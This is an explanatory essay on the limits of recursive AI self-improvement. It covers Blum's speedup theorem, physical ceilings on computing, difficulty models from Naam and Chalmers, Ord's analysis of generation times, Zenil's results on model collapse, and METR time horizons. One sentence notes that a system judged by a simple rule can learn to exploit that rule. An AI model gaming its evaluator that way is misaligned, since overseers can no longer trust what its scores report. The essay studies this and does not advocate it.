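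In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, by constructing a problem for which every program can be replaced by a much faster one. If one program takes t steps, for example, another might take only log₂ t steps on all but finitely many inputs, and a third would be faster still. A system working on such a problem could in principle improve forever, with a huge gain in every round. However, Hutter notes that the programs get longer and that no program can generate the whole sequence of them. Blum also designed these problems to have this property, and nobody has shown that useful problems such as factoring have it.

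### The doublings that physics allows

The energy efficiency of hardware can double only a limited number of times before it reaches the Landauer minimum. NVIDIA's Rubin chips use between 6,000 and 18 million times that minimum, depending on how many bits each operation erases, which leaves room for 13 to 24 doublings. Ordinary silicon would stop after about eight if Ho and colleagues are right about its ceiling.

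The power supply could also grow. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is 27 doublings from 1 gigawatt. The Sun's entire output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 58 doublings. Computers that added 1 per cent to the heat Earth absorbs from sunlight would use 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 20 doublings. Adding the doublings in efficiency to those in power gives the possible growth in operations per second:

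| Power supply | Silicon's estimated ceiling | Landauer limit, 3,000 bits erased per operation | Landauer limit, 1 bit erased per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 28 doublings | 33 doublings | 44 doublings |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 35 doublings | 40 doublings | 51 doublings |
| The Sun's entire output | 66 doublings | 71 doublings | 82 doublings |

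Even 28 doublings would multiply computing by about 270 million, and 82 would multiply it by about 5 × 10²⁴. The larger power supplies would need collectors and computers in space, which nobody can build at that scale today. Reversible computing could exceed the figures in the Landauer columns, but the limit that Margolus and Levitin found on the speed of any physical system would still apply.

These totals are very large, but steady doubling would use them up within a lifetime or so. At one doubling a year, all the sunlight reaching Earth would allow 40 years of growth, and the largest entry in the table would allow 82. Hardware growth at anything like that pace has to end, but the world's computing could reach a trillion times today's level first.

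The number of rounds of self-improvement in 40 doublings of computing depends on how much each round gains. The doublings would take about 2,800 rounds if each round made a system's hardware 1 per cent more productive, and about 12 if each round made it ten times as productive. Better algorithms would add gains that the table leaves out.

### When each step is harder than the last

Self-improvement could slow down long before it reached any physical limit. Naam argued this in two blog posts, because designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. Hertling (2014) praises the posts and then disputes them in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the model Naam used, in which "intelligence" means ability to do AI research.

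Suppose that building a system of level x takes x² units of effort, and that a level-1 system can build a level-2 system in one fixed period. It must then supply 4 units of effort per period. If effort is proportional to level, a system of level L supplies 4L units, so its successor has the level x for which x² = 4L. This means that x = 2√L, and the levels run

> 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, 3.83, ...

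The levels get closer to 4 without reaching it. A level-4 system would supply 16 units of effort, just enough to build another level-4 system. Every system in the sequence builds a better one, so there are infinitely many rounds of self-improvement, but nearly all the gain comes in the first ten, which bring the level to 3.99.

The ceiling depends on the assumption that each system has to build its successor from scratch, without using the work that went into its own design. This assumption has nothing to do with how hard intelligence is to achieve. In one post, Naam describes an AI twice as intelligent as its makers that could design only an AI 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that such an AI could copy itself with almost no effort.

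If a system can start from a copy of itself, it needs only the extra effort. Going from level L to level x then takes x² − L² units, so a system that supplies 4L units reaches x = √(L² + 4L). The levels run 1, 2.24, 3.73, 5.37, 7.10 and so on. The gain per round rises towards 2, there is no ceiling, and after 100 rounds the level is above 190. The same change removes the ceiling at other degrees of difficulty:

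| Effort needed for level x | Levels if each system starts from scratch | Levels if each system builds on earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 2, 4, 8, doubling every round | 1, 3, 9, 27, tripling every round |
| x² | 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, approaching 4 | 1, 2.24, 3.73, 5.37, with gains approaching 2 |
| x³ | 1, 2, 2.52, 2.72, approaching 2.83 | 1, 2.08, 2.95, 3.67, growing ever more slowly but without a ceiling |

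Extra time also removes the ceiling, even for systems that start from scratch. With x² difficulty, doubling the level from L to 2L takes 4L² units of effort, so a system that supplies 4L units per period needs L periods. Starting from level 1, it reaches level 2 after one period, level 4 after another two and level 8 after another four. Each round takes twice as long as the last but still doubles the level. More chips would have the same effect as more time, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that Naam's calculation holds computing power fixed.

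AI development falls between the two columns of the table. Developers often train a large new model from scratch, but they keep the code, the data and what they learned from earlier models.

Even a ceiling of 4 might not rule out superintelligence, depending on what level 1 means. If level 1 is the capability of a whole team of leading researchers, a system nearly four times as capable would be far ahead of any person, at least in AI research.

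According to Yampolskiy, Chalmers instead assumes that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design AI, and argues that small gains will then eventually add up to superintelligence. With a gain of 10 per cent per generation, 25 generations would multiply the starting level by nearly 11.

Naam and Chalmers therefore disagree about how much improvement a given amount of research brings as systems get better. No theorem about computation determines this. Hertling compares the whole question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which requires multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

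### How long each round takes

Economists have a standard way to describe returns to research. In an analysis published in August 2026, Ord explains how recent work applies it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the amount of computing used for research. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to C × A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. In the usual notation, efficiency grows at this rate:

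> dA/dt = k(CA)^λ A^φ

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ is less than 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and φ is lower if good ideas get harder to find. With a fixed amount of computing, the growth rate is proportional to Aʳ, where r = λ + φ.

If r is 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential but has no ceiling. Naam's x² model with accumulated effort behaves like the case r = 0, in which the level rises by a fixed amount each period. If r is greater than 1, the equation gives infinite efficiency after a finite time. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square reaches infinity after one unit of time.

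Ord argues that this last result comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. In reality, a system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so the level stays finite. It can still grow very fast. If each round adds the square of the current level, the levels run 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442.

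Self-improvement can reach infinity by a definite date only if the rounds shorten so fast that their total time is finite. In a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, and the process never reaches infinity, however much each round adds.

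Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better initial training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He expects the fast kinds of improvement to run out quickly unless the slower ones continue.

A minimum time per round greatly changes the outcome. Suppose that each round raises a system's level by 10 per cent, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the system completes 33 rounds in that time, and its level rises to about 23 times the original. From then on, the level roughly triples every year.

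Ord finds it plausible that progress would first speed up, then settle into exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off. He says it could level off well below the highest possible intelligence, for example because the system had become too complex to improve further. He doesn't find the absence of a true infinity very reassuring, because even research that ran only ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year.

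### Training on a model's own output

Returns to effort could also turn negative. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, studies a language model that learns increasingly from text it has written itself. Suppose that P is the distribution of real data and Qₜ is the distribution that the model produces in round t. The next model learns from a mixture:

> αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

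The number αₜ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside. Zenil argues that the models get worse if this share shrinks towards zero, for two reasons.

One effect is that rare things disappear. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 items and the model produces 1,000 items for its successor, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the phrase doesn't appear. If it doesn't, a successor that exactly copied the frequencies in its training data would never use the phrase, and neither would any later model. The output therefore tends to become less varied with each round.

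The other reason is that errors accumulate. Each new model learns its training data slightly wrong, and without real data nothing corrects those errors in the next model. If the errors are independent and equally large, the typical accumulated error after 100 rounds is ten times that of a single round.

A steady supply of outside information prevents both problems in Zenil's idealised setup, where each new model can represent its training mixture perfectly. If a tenth of every mixture is real data, the difference between the model and the real data shrinks by 10 per cent a round, and about 0.5 per cent of it remains after 50 rounds. Zenil also cites experiments in which models didn't collapse as long as real data kept accumulating.

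For Zenil, outside information includes simulation results, feedback from the environment and answers that an independent checker has approved, as well as human writing. He therefore exempts systems such as AlphaZero, which learned from results determined by the rules of chess. He writes that his theorems "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse".

He still thinks they count against the usual idea of a technological singularity, because he takes it to involve systems that depend less and less on anything outside themselves. But a system can stop depending on people and still depend on the outside world. An AI system that designs a training method, runs it and measures the resulting model gets outside information from every experiment, even if no human is involved.

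Zenil's more serious doubt is about subjects where answers can't be checked reliably. If another learned model judges the answers, it can drift along with the system it judges. A system judged by a simple rule can learn to exploit that rule. This suggests self-improvement should go furthest in areas like mathematics and programming, where proof checkers and tests give a fairly dependable signal. Experiments are needed to find out how far those gains would carry over to other subjects.

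### AI systems as AI researchers

AI systems already do parts of AI research. Ord's examples include finding better ways to train neural networks, helping to write code for new AI systems, and running experiments to improve them. If AI systems speed up only some parts of the research, the other parts will limit the speed of the whole process.

In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a widely used measure of AI progress called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Ord writes that time horizons on METR's set of routine professional computer tasks have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps even faster.

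Whether progress looks exponential can depend on the scale, though. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate. Each 400-point gain multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds.

Time horizons also don't measure the returns to effort directly. They have grown while companies were adding chips and employing human researchers, so the trend doesn't show how much of the progress came from AI improving AI. To find out, someone would have to vary the AI research effort while keeping the hardware and the human contribution fixed.

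Ord also warns against reading too much into time horizons. If a model makes mistakes at random, once every 10 hours of work on average, it completes a 7-hour task about half the time, so its horizon is about 7 hours. Cutting the mistakes to one every 100 hours raises the horizon to about 70 hours. A model that never made a mistake on the kinds of task in the test would have an infinite horizon, but it might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

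Even accurate measurements of recent progress couldn't settle how far self-improvement will go, because high returns may fall later and low returns may rise. Ord suggests also tracking how quickly the rounds are getting shorter, and says it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report their generation times.
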